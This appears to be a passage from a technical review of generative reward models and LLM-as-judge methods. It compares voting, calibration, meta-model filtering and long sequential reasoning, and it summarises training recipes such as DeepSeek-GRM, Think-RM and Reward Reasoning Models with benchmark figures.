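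Here u = βs, η = η₀ + γt, and Z is the sum of the three numerators. The method fits β, η₀ and γ on 5% of the items, usually 50 to 100, by minimising a measure of error in the predicted probabilities. It then picks the verdict with the lowest expected error, where choosing the wrong response counts as an error of 2 and confusing a tie with a win counts as 1. This amounts to declaring a response the winner if its probability of winning is above one half, and declaring a tie otherwise.

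This example uses made-up values of β = 2, η₀ = 1 and γ = 1. If seven of twelve judgments favor the first response, two favor the second and three are ties, the first response has a probability of 0.69 and wins. If the split is five, four and three, its probability is only 0.42 and the result is a tie, even though the first response still has the most votes.

Dadkhahi and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from RewardBench 2 and two sets of translations. This table shows how often it agreed with the correct label, which could be a tie, for some of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge:

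| Task | Calibrated, 4 votes | Calibrated, 12 votes | Majority, 4 votes | Majority, 12 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 53.6% | 56.6% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| Precise instructions | 57.2% | 60.5% | 55.6% | 53.0% |
| Maths | 70.9% | 72.3% | 65.8% | 63.5% |
| Safety | 69.1% | 72.3% | 65.0% | 63.0% |
| Chinese–English translation | 58.3% | 60.7% | 51.5% | 53.9% |

The calibrated rule was more accurate than majority voting on all eight tasks. It improved with more votes, while majority voting got slightly worse on all six RewardBench 2 tasks. Other rules, including weighting votes by the model's confidence and asking the model to pick or write a consensus judgment, did not reliably beat majority voting. On the precise-instructions task, the calibrated rule also beat a judge that had the same labelled items as examples in its prompt, so access to labels does not fully explain the gain.

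But the gain comes entirely from deciding when to declare a tie. As long as β is positive, the model gives the response with more votes a higher probability, so without ties it would return the same winner as a majority vote. It therefore cannot help on benchmarks like RM-Bench, where every pair has a winner.

The RewardBench 2 tasks were well suited to this method because about half the pairs were ties, which Dadkhahi and colleagues made by pairing two acceptable responses or two unacceptable ones. On the factuality task, 53.3% of the pairs were ties, but majority voting declared a tie in only about 6%. Some of the judge's "errors" on these ties may be reasonable preferences, since two wrong answers need not be equally bad. On Chinese–English translation, majority voting declared too many ties, about 49% compared with 18% in the human consensus.

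On the translation data, Dadkhahi and colleagues compared the judge with eight human raters. They left out one rater at a time and measured how often that rater and the judge each agreed with the majority of the others. With two votes, the calibrated judge agreed with the majority more often than four of the eight raters did. With twelve votes, it did better than seven of them, and further votes added little.

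Calibration needs few labels, but they have to suit the task. On the two tasks where Dadkhahi and colleagues report the comparison, just 20 labelled items were enough to beat majority voting, and the gains levelled off by about 100 items. A calibration fitted on one RewardBench 2 task usually worked on the others, though the one fitted on the factuality task transferred poorly. Calibrations rarely transferred between RewardBench 2 and translation.

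### The first trained judges

Three papers from 2024 trained generative reward models that could benefit from repeated sampling, and each combined the samples differently.

The verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained checks a single solution. It writes out its reasoning R and then answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether the solution is correct. Its score is the average probability of "Yes" over K samples of reasoning:

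$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, R_i)$$

This method takes the mean of the probabilities, though the paper calls it majority voting. Averaging suits best-of-N selection because counting "Yes" verdicts would leave many solutions tied.

The verifiers, small models from Google's Gemma family, were trained by supervised fine-tuning on written checks of solutions. They became better checkers when they also learned to imitate correct solutions, and when they were trained on several different checks of each solution, perhaps because the errors in those checks varied. On grade-school maths, two sampled checks were enough to beat a single check by greedy decoding (temperature 0). With the same number of votes, the trained verifiers also beat the more capable Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was only prompted.

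The generative verifier beat the scalar verifier even with a single written check, and voting was not the main source of the improvement over scalar models. On college maths, picking the best of 32 solutions gave 53.0% accuracy with the scalar verifier and 56.1% with the generative verifier using 32 votes.

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1-8B as a pairwise judge on its own judgments. They fine-tuned one version only on judgments that reached the right verdict. They trained another with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of judgments on the same item, one right and one wrong, and makes the right one more probable relative to the wrong one.

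With a majority vote over 32 sampled judgments, the untrained judge agreed with the labels on 67.75% of held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. Training on successes alone left it at 67.4%, while DPO raised it to 73.9%, about the same as a Bradley-Terry reward model. The judge used 32 votes in all three cases, so the differences between its scores come from training.

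Fine-tuning on successful judgments may help so little because the model could already write them, and the training doesn't show it which judgments are bad. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar result for judges of creative writing, with labels from another reward model. Fine-tuning on successes raised accuracy from 60.0% to 60.7%, while reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it to 83.2%. Voting added modest further gains for judges that already reasoned before answering.

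The third model, CLoud, is semi-scalar, with a separate numerical layer that produces the score. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) sample several critiques and average the resulting scores. On RewardBench, CLoud beat ordinary reward models by 4.65 points with a smaller base model and by 5.84 points with a larger one. These gains come from writing a critique at all, and in a later test, sampling several critiques added almost nothing.

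### How DeepSeek-GRM learns to judge

That later test is part of the DeepSeek paper, in which Liu and colleagues tried to train a judge that would gain more from voting. DeepSeek-GRM is a pointwise generative reward model, and its main version starts from Google's Gemma-2-27B. In each judgment, it first writes its own principles, which are criteria for the question at hand, usually with weights. For a programming task, these might be 40% for correctness, 30% for readability, 20% for unusual inputs and 10% for efficiency. It then critiques each response against the principles and gives each response a score from 1 to 10. Because the model samples the principles too, different judgments of the same responses can use different criteria.

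A preliminary experiment suggested that the choice of principles matters. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% with no principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. Liu and colleagues also filtered principles written by GPT-4o, keeping only those that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict, and Gemma scored 68.0% with these. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles (75.9%, against 76.1% without any) and 1.7 points from the filtered ones. The filter used the labels of the test items, so the scores with filtered principles probably overstate how much good principles can help.

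Training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on judgments from an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, which judges each item three times. Liu and colleagues discard judgments that reach the wrong verdict, and drop items as too easy if the model gets them right all three times. If an item is so hard that three attempts rarely produce a right verdict, they can add the correct answer to the prompt and ask for one more judgment. Given this hint, the model sometimes goes straight to the known answer without working through the problem, especially on reasoning tasks. The second stage is meant to address this weakness of fine-tuning.

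The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, in groups of four judgments. A judgment receives +1 if it scores the response labelled best strictly higher than every other response, and −1 otherwise. An 8–8 tie therefore counts as a failure, which trains the judge to separate responses. For items with a single response, the judge answers 0 or 1 and receives +1 for a correct answer. Using −1 instead of 0 for a failure doesn't change the advantages, since GRPO standardises the rewards within each group. Liu and colleagues also needed a fairly strong penalty for drifting from the reference model, because with a weak one the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of items, such as ordinary chat.

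Reinforcement learning raised greedy accuracy from 68.8% to 69.9%, averaged over RewardBench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness in which some items have more than two responses. When the first stage left out the sampled judgments and trained the model only on general instructions, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 66.1% to 68.7%, so the final accuracy was nearly as high.

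This reward depends on labels. *ConsistRM* (2026) replaces them with a training signal based on the consistency of the model's own judgments. This method improved Qwen3-14B by 1.3 points and Llama 3.1-8B by 1.6. However, a judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When one variant rewarded confidence in individual tokens, the model became overconfident in wrong tokens, its outputs grew more alike, and its performance fell. A judge trained this way would also produce less varied judgments for a vote to combine.

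### What voting adds to DeepSeek-GRM

Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-GRM with other judges that they built from the same base model and, where possible, the same data. Samples used a temperature of 0.5, and each figure is the average over the four benchmarks:

| Judge | Greedy | 1 sample | 8 votes | 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judge, majority vote | 67.8% | 67.0% | 67.6% | |
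| CLoud, average score | 68.7% | 68.5% | 68.8% | |
| DeepSeek-GRM before reinforcement learning, summed scores | 68.8% | 67.8% | 69.3% | |
| DeepSeek-GRM, summed scores | 69.9% | 67.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% |

The paper highlights DeepSeek-GRM's 3.1-point gain when it goes from one sample to 32. But a single judgment with greedy decoding scores 69.9%, so 32 votes add only 1.1 points to the best result without voting. The other two points make up for accuracy lost by sampling at random. More than half of the 1.1-point average gain comes from RewardBench, where accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.5%. The other three benchmarks gained 0.6 or 0.7 points each.

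The pairwise judge gains 0.6 points from eight votes and ends up slightly below its own greedy score. Liu and colleagues call it "LLM-as-a-Judge", but they gave it the same two stages of training rather than only prompting it. One likely reason for its small gain is that each vote records only which response is better. When they weighted the votes by the probability of the verdict token, eight votes reached 68.1%. The judge also could not learn from training items with a single response, so the voting rule may not explain the whole difference.

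CLoud gains only 0.3 points from averaging, for a different reason. Its critiques vary a lot between samples, but the numerical layer gives them nearly the same score. Using a single random sample instead of greedy decoding lowers its result by just 0.2 points, so averaging has little random error to remove.

Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek-GRM better suited to voting. It barely changed the accuracy of a single random sample (67.8% before, 67.9% after), but it raised accuracy with eight votes from 69.3% to 70.6%. The reward scored one judgment at a time, so it did not directly measure the quality of a vote.

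Liu and colleagues suggest that voting works because each set of principles represents a different point of view, and more of them give a fuller picture. Their own test offers only limited support for this, because adding principles did little to increase the gain from voting. Without principles, the judge scored 67.5% with greedy decoding and 68.0% with eight votes, a gain of 0.5 points. With principles, the gain was 0.7 points. The principles did improve accuracy by over two points, both with greedy decoding and with voting.

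The paper also compares voting with using a larger model. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5%, and one greedy judgment from a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4%. However, the larger version was trained without reinforcement learning and on much less data, so the result does not show that voting matches a larger model trained the same way.

### Filtering judgments before the vote

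Summing the judgments counts poor ones as much as good ones. To filter out the poor ones, Liu and colleagues trained a meta reward model, a scalar model that takes the question, the responses and one complete judgment, and predicts whether the judgment reached the right verdict. Its training data includes right and wrong judgments from DeepSeek-GRM itself, so that it learns to recognise the mistakes DeepSeek-GRM makes. By default, only the half of the judgments that the meta reward model scores highest are summed.

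One of the paper's examples asks for a JavaScript function that computes a number sequence. Response 1 adds an extra term by mistake, and response 2 is correct. In the table, the scores are in the original order, although the second and third judgments saw the responses reversed:

| Judgment | Response 1 | Response 2 | Meta score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | −15.78 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 1.67 |
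| Total | 20 | 27 | |

The first judgment wrongly found an error in both responses, while the other two judgments identified the extra term. Response 2 has the higher total score even with the first judgment included, and that judgment's very low meta score would have excluded it from the vote.

Across the four benchmarks, filtering raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.0% with eight samples and from 71.0% to 72.8% with 32, so eight filtered samples did better than 32 unfiltered ones. The meta model adds little computation because it only reads each judgment and outputs a number. The full system gains 2.9 points over greedy decoding, and 1.8 of those points come from the meta model.

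Filtering can also correct some systematic errors, which plain voting cannot, because a good filter can discard a wrong majority and leave a correct minority in charge. How far to go depends on the benchmark. These results all start from 32 judgments:

| Judgments kept | RewardBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32, no filter | 88.5% | 65.3% | 60.4% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
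| Best 16 | 90.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.3% | 72.8% |
| Best 8 | 89.7% | 67.2% | 64.7% | 69.1% | 72.7% |
| Best 1 | 88.5% | 67.1% | 65.2% | 65.2% | 71.5% |

Keeping only the top judgment worked best on PPE correctness. On RMB, it scored 4.5 points lower than using no filter, so keeping several judgments worked better there.

The meta model may do more than check the reasoning. Its input includes the question and the responses, so it can also assess which response is better and favour judgments that agree with that assessment. A scalar reward model that Liu and colleagues trained from the same base shows a similar pattern, scoring 66.7% on PPE correctness but only 57.9% on RMB. The results move closer to that model's as the filter removes more judgments. Part of the 1.8 points may therefore come from adding a second judge with different strengths, as in a panel.

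## What can one long judgment do that many short ones cannot?

Votes, sums and filters work on finished judgments, so they can only use what those judgments contain. A longer judgment can contain findings that a short one rarely or never does, because it has room for more checks and later checks can build on earlier results.

### One false step in a fluent solution

Suppose a judge compares two solutions to a maths problem, a fluent one with a false step among its twelve and a clumsy one that is correct. A short judgment has room to check only three steps carefully, so it finds the false one with probability 0.25. Otherwise it prefers the fluent solution.

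By the jury theorem's formula, a majority of fifteen such judgments is right about 1.7% of the time, although a single one is right 25% of the time. Yet the probability that at least one of the fifteen finds the error is 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%. Majority voting loses that finding because it counts only verdicts, so a verdict based on a specific false equation gets the same weight as one based on a tidy layout.

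One judgment that checks all twelve steps would reach the error. It would be about four times as long as a short judgment, so it would use roughly a quarter of the vote's tokens. Even if it missed the error one time in ten, it would be right 90% of the time.

A different rule could rescue the short judgments. The judge could reject the fluent solution whenever a few of the fifteen report an error in it. The price is false alarms. Suppose that when a fluent solution is sound, each short judgment still reports an error 5% of the time:

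| Objections needed, out of 15 | False step caught | Sound solution rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| 2 | 92.0% | 17.1% |
| 3 | 76.4% | 3.6% |
| 8 (majority) | 1.7% | almost 0% |

Acting on a single objection would reject more than half of the sound solutions, but requiring three works fairly well. Choosing that threshold requires knowing the two error rates, which takes labelled examples, and the method works only if false alarms are random. If a sound solution has an unusual step that half the judgments misread, it will nearly always receive three objections. A further call could check whether an objection is correct, since confirming that step seven divides by zero is easier than noticing it. But that call needs the result of an earlier one, so it already involves a small amount of sequential reasoning.

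*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a competitive programming system that uses the strictest version of this rule. A model writes a program and then judges it eight times. If any verdict is unfavourable, the system picks one such verdict at random and passes its reasoning to the model, which uses it to revise the program. False alarms do damage here too, because they can lead the model to spoil a correct program. When two versions get the same number of favourable verdicts, the system keeps the earlier one.

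### Steps that need the previous result

Fifteen short judgments could in principle cover twelve steps between them, but some checks can't be divided this way. Suppose a program updates a number forty times, each time from its previous value, and a response gives the final value as 17. A judgment with room for only ten updates is too short to check this. Fifteen such judgments would repeat the same ten updates, because none of them could start at the eleventh without the result of the tenth.

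In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove that for some problems of this kind, voting over short chains of reasoning is no practical substitute for one long chain. In their task, the model receives a list of links between numbered points, in random order. The points form two separate networks of the same shape. The model must decide which of two endpoints, t₁ or t₂, is in the same network as a starting point s. A random guess is right half the time, as with a pairwise verdict.

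Their first theorem compares one long chain with a majority vote over very short ones. If the chain's length can grow as a fixed power of the number of points in the network, n, a transformer (the standard design for language models) can solve every case by searching the network link by link. If instead each chain has a constant number of tokens, however large the network is, and the number of votes can grow as any fixed power of n, there are arbitrarily large networks on which the vote is barely better than a coin flip.

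The reason is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a constant number of tokens allows only a constant number of sequential computing stages. Taking a majority adds just one more. The theorem assumes that TC⁰, the class of circuits with a constant number of stages, cannot solve every problem in L, the class of problems that need very little memory. This is a common conjecture in complexity theory, and deciding whether two points are connected is among the hardest problems in L.

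The exponential gap in the paper's subtitle comes from another theorem, about a simplified model of reasoning. In that model, each step looks up the neighbours of one point, and the search can only proceed from points it has already found. The network is a row of d junctions. Two routes lead from each junction to the next, one with l links and one with 2l, and nothing at the junction shows which is shorter. For any δ between 0 and 1:

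- Some search with (1 + δ) · 2ld look-ups is right with probability at least 1 − e^(−δ²d/2).
- Every search with at most (1 − δ) · 1.5ld look-ups is right with probability at most ½ + e^(−3δ²d/4).

The shortest path has ld links. With 100 junctions and δ = 0.25, a search 2.5 times as long as that path is right at least 95.6% of the time. A search 1.125 times as long as the path is right at most 50.9% of the time, because it reaches the end only if it guesses the shorter route at unusually many junctions. A majority vote would need about 550 independent votes with 50.9% accuracy to be right two-thirds of the time. With 200 junctions, it would need more than six million votes.

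Experiments showed the same pattern. Small transformers trained to write only the shortest path succeeded about as often as guessing at every junction, which works once in 48 tries for a network of depth three and once in 768 for depth five. Accepting any chain with a valid path, which is like acting on a single well-founded objection, worked better than a majority vote but still needed exponentially many samples. Three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B, needed roughly a thousand tokens to beat guessing on a small network, and voting helped little below that length.

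The simplified model is a heuristic, and Mirtaheri and colleagues state that it has no direct theoretical backing. They also found that once a chain is long enough, adding votes is a better use of computation than making the chain longer.

The theorem matters most for judging when the judge has to work out something that the response does not show. If a response only states that s connects to t₁, the judge has to search the network for a path. If the response lists the path, the judge can check each link independently, so short judgments could share the work, provided that their findings are then combined. Most written solutions show some steps and skip others. The theorem does not apply to judging whether a reply is polite or well organised, because these questions involve no long chain of dependent steps.

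### Equal budgets, opposite results

Studies of problem solving have compared the two approaches at equal token budgets, and their results conflict. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, gave five open models three, six or nine attempts at each question, with up to 4,096 tokens per attempt. The attempts were either independent or sequential, with the model reviewing its earlier reasoning at each step of the sequence. Sequential attempts were more accurate in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six sequential attempts and 30.0% with six independent ones.

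The limit of 4,096 tokens may explain much of this advantage. A hard competition problem can take more, and an independent attempt that runs out of tokens contributes no valid answer, while the next attempt in a sequence can continue the unfinished work. Consistent with this, the average gap is 18.6 points on the two AIME tests but only 4.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The sequential method also voted over the answers from its successive attempts, so the study did not compare reasoning alone with voting alone.

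The programming system described above also did better when it repeatedly revised one program than when it wrote several independent programs and picked the one with the most favourable verdicts. The first attempt used about 60,000 tokens. At 160,000 tokens, revision solved about 49% of 456 hard problems and independent attempts solved about 45%. Revision levelled off at about 55% after about 500,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning had trained the model to write, judge and revise together, and each revision started from a specific criticism.

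Zhang and colleagues also provide some evidence about judging itself. They had an early version of the model write eight programs per problem, without revisions, and varied the number of verdicts on each. Going from one verdict to eight raised accuracy from about 43% to 48%, while a perfect judge would have reached 54%. They conclude that accuracy was limited mainly by the model's ability to tell right programs from wrong ones. Before reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted about 96% of correct programs, but 22% of the programs it accepted were wrong. Training cut that share to about 11%, with verdicts averaging about 10,000 tokens.

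Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, reached the opposite conclusion about sequential work. They tested three small reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on maths problems. Whenever a model was about to stop thinking, they made it continue by inserting the word "Wait". The smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.2% at 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. When they instead used the same 16,000 tokens for independent attempts and took a majority vote, its accuracy was about 10 points higher than with normal thinking.

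They attribute the rise and fall to randomness. In their simplified model, answers follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the reward is another bell curve, centred on the best answer μ* with variance τ². The expected reward is then:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma^2+\tau^2)}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu^*-\mu)^2}{2(\sigma^2+\tau^2)}\right)$$

If the model's typical answer is far from the best one, more spread helps at first because some answers land closer to it. The reward peaks when σ² + τ² equals (μ* − μ)², and more spread then lowers it by putting more answers too far from the best one on either side. Measurements on the smallest model partly support this account. The entropy of its answers on GSM8K, a measure of how much they vary, rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the thinking grew from 385 to about 6,100 tokens. But this doesn't show that the early gain came from luck instead of better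 reasoning, since the model could also have corrected some mistakes.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because each study added a different kind of sequential work. Inserting "Wait" makes a model continue past the point where it would have stopped, without indicating what to reconsider. The programming model was trained to revise and had a specific objection to answer. Neither is quite the same as a judge that has learned to check an answer at length and stops when it is done. Methods that use the same number of tokens can also require different amounts of computation, because the computation for attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the earlier ones, grows with the square of the text's length. One text of 16,000 tokens therefore takes more computation than sixteen texts of 1,000 tokens each.

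In a more recent comparison, *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted every call, including those for criticism and selection, towards a budget capped at a multiple of what one attempt uses. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 76.7% of 60 maths problems in a single attempt, 80.0% when it could criticise and revise its answer, and 86.7% when it wrote three answers and then chose one. Both methods had the same cap, but choosing among three answers used almost twice as much of it as revision did. Qwen3-Next-80B gained nothing from either method. On 160 tasks that involved operating apps, where a mistaken action cannot simply be undone, reviewing the work every two steps lowered the DeepSeek model's success rate from 48.7% to 34.4%.

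Yang and colleagues also give a simple condition for when revision pays. If p is the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by:

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

Revision improves accuracy only if the starting accuracy p is below r/(r + d), where r is the fraction of wrong answers it corrects and d is the fraction of right answers it spoils. If it corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, it helps a model that starts below 80% accuracy and hurts one that starts above. The same arithmetic applies to a judge that reconsiders its verdict, so a second look can help on hard comparisons and hurt on easy ones.

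### Getting stuck on an early answer

A long judgment can correct its early mistakes, but it can also build on them. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, tested three possible explanations for why independent attempts did better than successive ones on competition maths and programming.

The first explanation was that independent attempts benefit from voting or from picking the best program. Applying the same selection to the successive attempts narrowed the gap in programming but did not close it. The second explanation was that earlier attempts make the input too long. Adding as many as 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the input made no real difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 62.2% with no added code and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of it.

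The explanation that held up was a lack of exploration. Successive solutions were more alike than independent ones, and some were exact copies. When all earlier solutions stayed in the input, Gemini 2.5 Flash eventually used fewer than 2,000 thinking tokens for each new one. Attention maps of Qwen3-14B showed that it copied patterns from its earlier answers, whether right or wrong.

Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions but not the number of tokens. The successive attempts involved less thinking, so part of their disadvantage may come from using less computation. Better feedback also removed most of the gap. When the models saw the errors from every test, including hidden ones, successive attempts caught up with independent ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter one. A judge rarely gets feedback this good, because it would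 already need to know what was wrong with the response.

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly repeated revision gets stuck. It calls a set of answers an attractor if the process is unlikely to leave the set after entering it. Across 27 combinations of method, model and test, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within four iterations. An attractor is harmless if it contains the right answer. But when two runs on the same question both ended in attractors, in 15.4% of pairs one attractor contained only wrong answers while the other included the right answer. Therefore, at least 7.7% of these attractors contained only wrong answers even though the model could have reached the right one.

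Switching between two models during the process reduced the chance that a run would enter an attractor by an average of 21.2 percentage points. Runs that switched models also reached correct answers that the same amount of independent sampling missed. The argument for using a mixed panel of judges is similar.

These experiments used separate rounds of problem solving, while a long judgment is usually one continuous text, but the risk for a judge is probably similar. If it judges the fluent solution sound in the first few lines, it may generate thousands more tokens defending that view, whereas independent judgments at least start afresh each time.

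### Reasoning past the right answer

Sometimes a model reaches the right answer and then changes it to a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off each reasoning text after every step and made the model answer at that point. When a model keeps reasoning after reaching a correct answer, they call it verbose overthinking if the final answer is still correct and harmful overthinking if it is wrong.

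On GPQA, Qwen3's final answer was right in 55.8% of attempts, and in another 22.1% it reached the right answer but didn't keep it. On the 2025 AIME, the figures were 58.3% and 33.3%. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy to 77.9% on GPQA and 91.7% on AIME, but that requires already knowing the answer.

These figures overstate what a realistic stopping rule could gain. A model that wavers between four options may land on the right one by chance, and the ideal rule counts that as a success. The problem would be worse for a judge with two possible verdicts, because a judge that switches between them must have held the right one at some point. Chance can't fully explain the figures, though. On questions about images, harmful overthinking was about twice as common when the model had to write its own answer as when it chose from a list, even though a correct guess is less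 likely without a list.

Caldarella and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no answer key. It ends the reasoning once the answer has stayed the same for several steps. For models that reason about images, stopping after five unchanged steps cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 8.9. But accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. An answer that has stopped changing may still be wrong, and stopping early removes the chance to correct it.

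### Running out of room

A judgment ends with its verdict, so it may have no verdict if it reaches its thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens it can use. The system can force a verdict at that point, but that verdict is based on an unfinished check. In the network task, the reasoning models used many of their first thousand tokens to describe a general approach before they began to search, so with a smaller budget they had to guess. If one of sixteen judgments in a vote reaches the limit, the other fifteen can still produce a verdict, but a single long judgment has no replacement.

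## How is a reward model trained to reason at length?

Allowing a model more tokens for reasoning doesn't help if it stops early. Before any training, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct wrote only about 350 tokens per judgment in Hong and colleagues' tests. Training therefore has to make the model reason at length and reach the right verdict more often. To improve the verdicts, nearly every recipe uses labelled comparisons and reinforcement learning. To get longer reasoning, developers can train the model to imitate long judgments, start from a model that already reasons at length, or hope that reinforcement learning alone lengthens the judgments.

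### Copying long judgments, then refining them

Think-RM, the recipe of Hong and colleagues, starts by fine-tuning Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct to reproduce the reasoning and verdicts of the open reasoning model QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B wrote ten judgments for each item in HelpSteer2-Preference. Hong and colleagues discarded those whose verdict differed from the human label and kept the longest of the rest, dropping any item with no matching verdict. This left about 6,000 items for the binary version, which only picks a response, and about 4,000 for the graded version, where a verdict had to match the label exactly on a scale from −3 to 3.

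Allowing ten attempts makes this filter lenient. If QwQ-32B has only a 20% chance of reaching the right verdict on an item, at least one of its ten judgments will still be right 89% of the time, and the judgment that is kept may be correct by luck.

The second stage is GRPO, with groups of eight judgments and a reward for accuracy only. In the binary version a judgment earns 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. In the graded version, with s as the label and ŝ as the verdict, it earns:

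$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{s} = s \\ 0.5 & \text{if } \hat{s} \neq s \text{ but both have the same sign} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the label is 3, a verdict of 3 gets the full reward, a verdict of 1 or 2 gets half, and any negative verdict gets nothing. The copying stage took only about one hour and the reinforcement learning about three, on eight GPUs.

The table shows the binary version's accuracy and average length after each stage:

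| Benchmark | After copying | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 74.9%, 1,336 tokens | 81.5%, 1,019 tokens |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 71.5%, 1,588 tokens | 73.3%, 1,125 tokens |
| RewardBench | 85.4%, 2,267 tokens | 86.4%, 1,423 tokens |
| RM-Bench | 75.2%, 3,229 tokens | 75.1%, 1,799 tokens |

Reinforcement learning helped most on held-out items from the training dataset and not at all on RM-Bench, where copying had already raised accuracy from 63.8% to 75.2%. It shortened the judgments on every test set, by almost half on RM-Bench, although the reward has no term for length.

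Hong and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the copied traces, since QwQ-32B had not been trained specifically for judging. A limit of 4,096 tokens per judgment during reinforcement learning may also have contributed, because a judgment that runs past the limit has no verdict to reward. But judgments on HelpSteer2 items averaged only about 1,300 tokens at the start, so few can have reached the limit.

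The trained model sometimes rechecks its reasoning while making a judgment. In one case, it leans towards the more complete of two recipes for an Indonesian tofu dish, then reconsiders because that recipe uses plain soy sauce instead of the sweeter kecap manis that the dish calls for. In another, it solves a geometry problem by a different route, gets 315, and rejects the response that answers 363.

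### Which long judgments to copy

Hong and colleagues compared keeping the longest correct trace with keeping the shortest. The model trained to copy the longest traces was more accurate on every benchmark and wrote longer judgments. Both models were trained on the same items, so the difference must come from the traces.

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Think-J*, seem to report the opposite. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 judgments written by DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. The fine-tuned model scored 75.4% on RewardBench when those judgments were chosen at random and 74.2% when they were the ones with the longest traces.

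However, Hong and colleagues chose among ten traces for the same item, while Huang and colleagues chose among different items. The items with the longest traces were mostly about code and maths, so the training set lost variety. Together, the results suggest that a longer judgment of a given item makes a better example, but that length is a poor guide to which items to include.

Selecting items by difficulty worked better. When Huang and colleagues picked items that the untrained model had judged wrongly, the trained model scored 76.1%. The source of the items mattered more than either way of selecting them. With 1,000 random items from Chatbot Arena, whose labels are noisier, the model scored only 68.3%, slightly below its score before training.

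From 10,000 labelled comparisons, they kept those that a judge got wrong at least once in three tries. After they removed near-duplicates and checked the labels, only 707 remained. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces were very long, so they clipped them. Training Llama-3-8B to copy the 707 clipped traces raised its RewardBench score from 68.8% to 76.5%. A few hundred examples are evidently enough to teach a model of this size to reason before giving a verdict.

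### Starting from a model that already reasons

Another way to get long reasoning is to start with a model that already reasons at length. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes judges, called RRMs, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They start from versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Training uses no written judgments, only pairs of responses labelled to show which is better. The judge reasons, picks one of the two, and receives a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if not. Under GRPO, this has the same effect as Think-RM's rewards of 1 and 0.

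Reward models still need examples to learn to judge at length. The RRMs start from DeepSeek's fine-tuned models, which were trained on 800,000 examples, according to *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). Those examples taught long reasoning in general, so the RRMs only had to learn to apply it to judging. Think-RM starts from a model without that preparation and needs about 6,000 traces instead.

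The RRMs also used far more labelled comparisons, about 420,000. Some came from existing preference data, and GPT-4o labelled others by picking the better of two responses. About 180,000 came from questions with known answers. Small models wrote several solutions to each question, a program checked them, and each comparison paired a right solution with a wrong one. Such labels are reliable and easy to produce, but they exist only where a program can check the answer.

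To see what training had changed, the study counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in the judgments of the 32-billion-parameter model and its starting model:

| Pattern | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Switching perspective or strategy | 33.7% | 40.6% |
| Checking earlier steps | 52.8% | 63.3% |
| Comparing options | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| Breaking the problem into parts | 16.9% | 8.4% |

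Keyword counts suggest that the trained judge compares and rechecks more, and that it less often works through the problem as if it had to solve it. But a model can write "wait" without finding anything, and Ghosal and colleagues found that inserting the word repeatedly eventually makes answers worse.

Better evidence comes from DirectJudge, a control trained from the same starting model on the same data, but to give the verdict without reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, DirectJudge scored 90.4% on RewardBench overall and the RRM scored 91.2%. The gap was much larger in the reasoning section, where DirectJudge scored 90.9% and the RRM scored 98.3%.

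### Reinforcement learning without long examples

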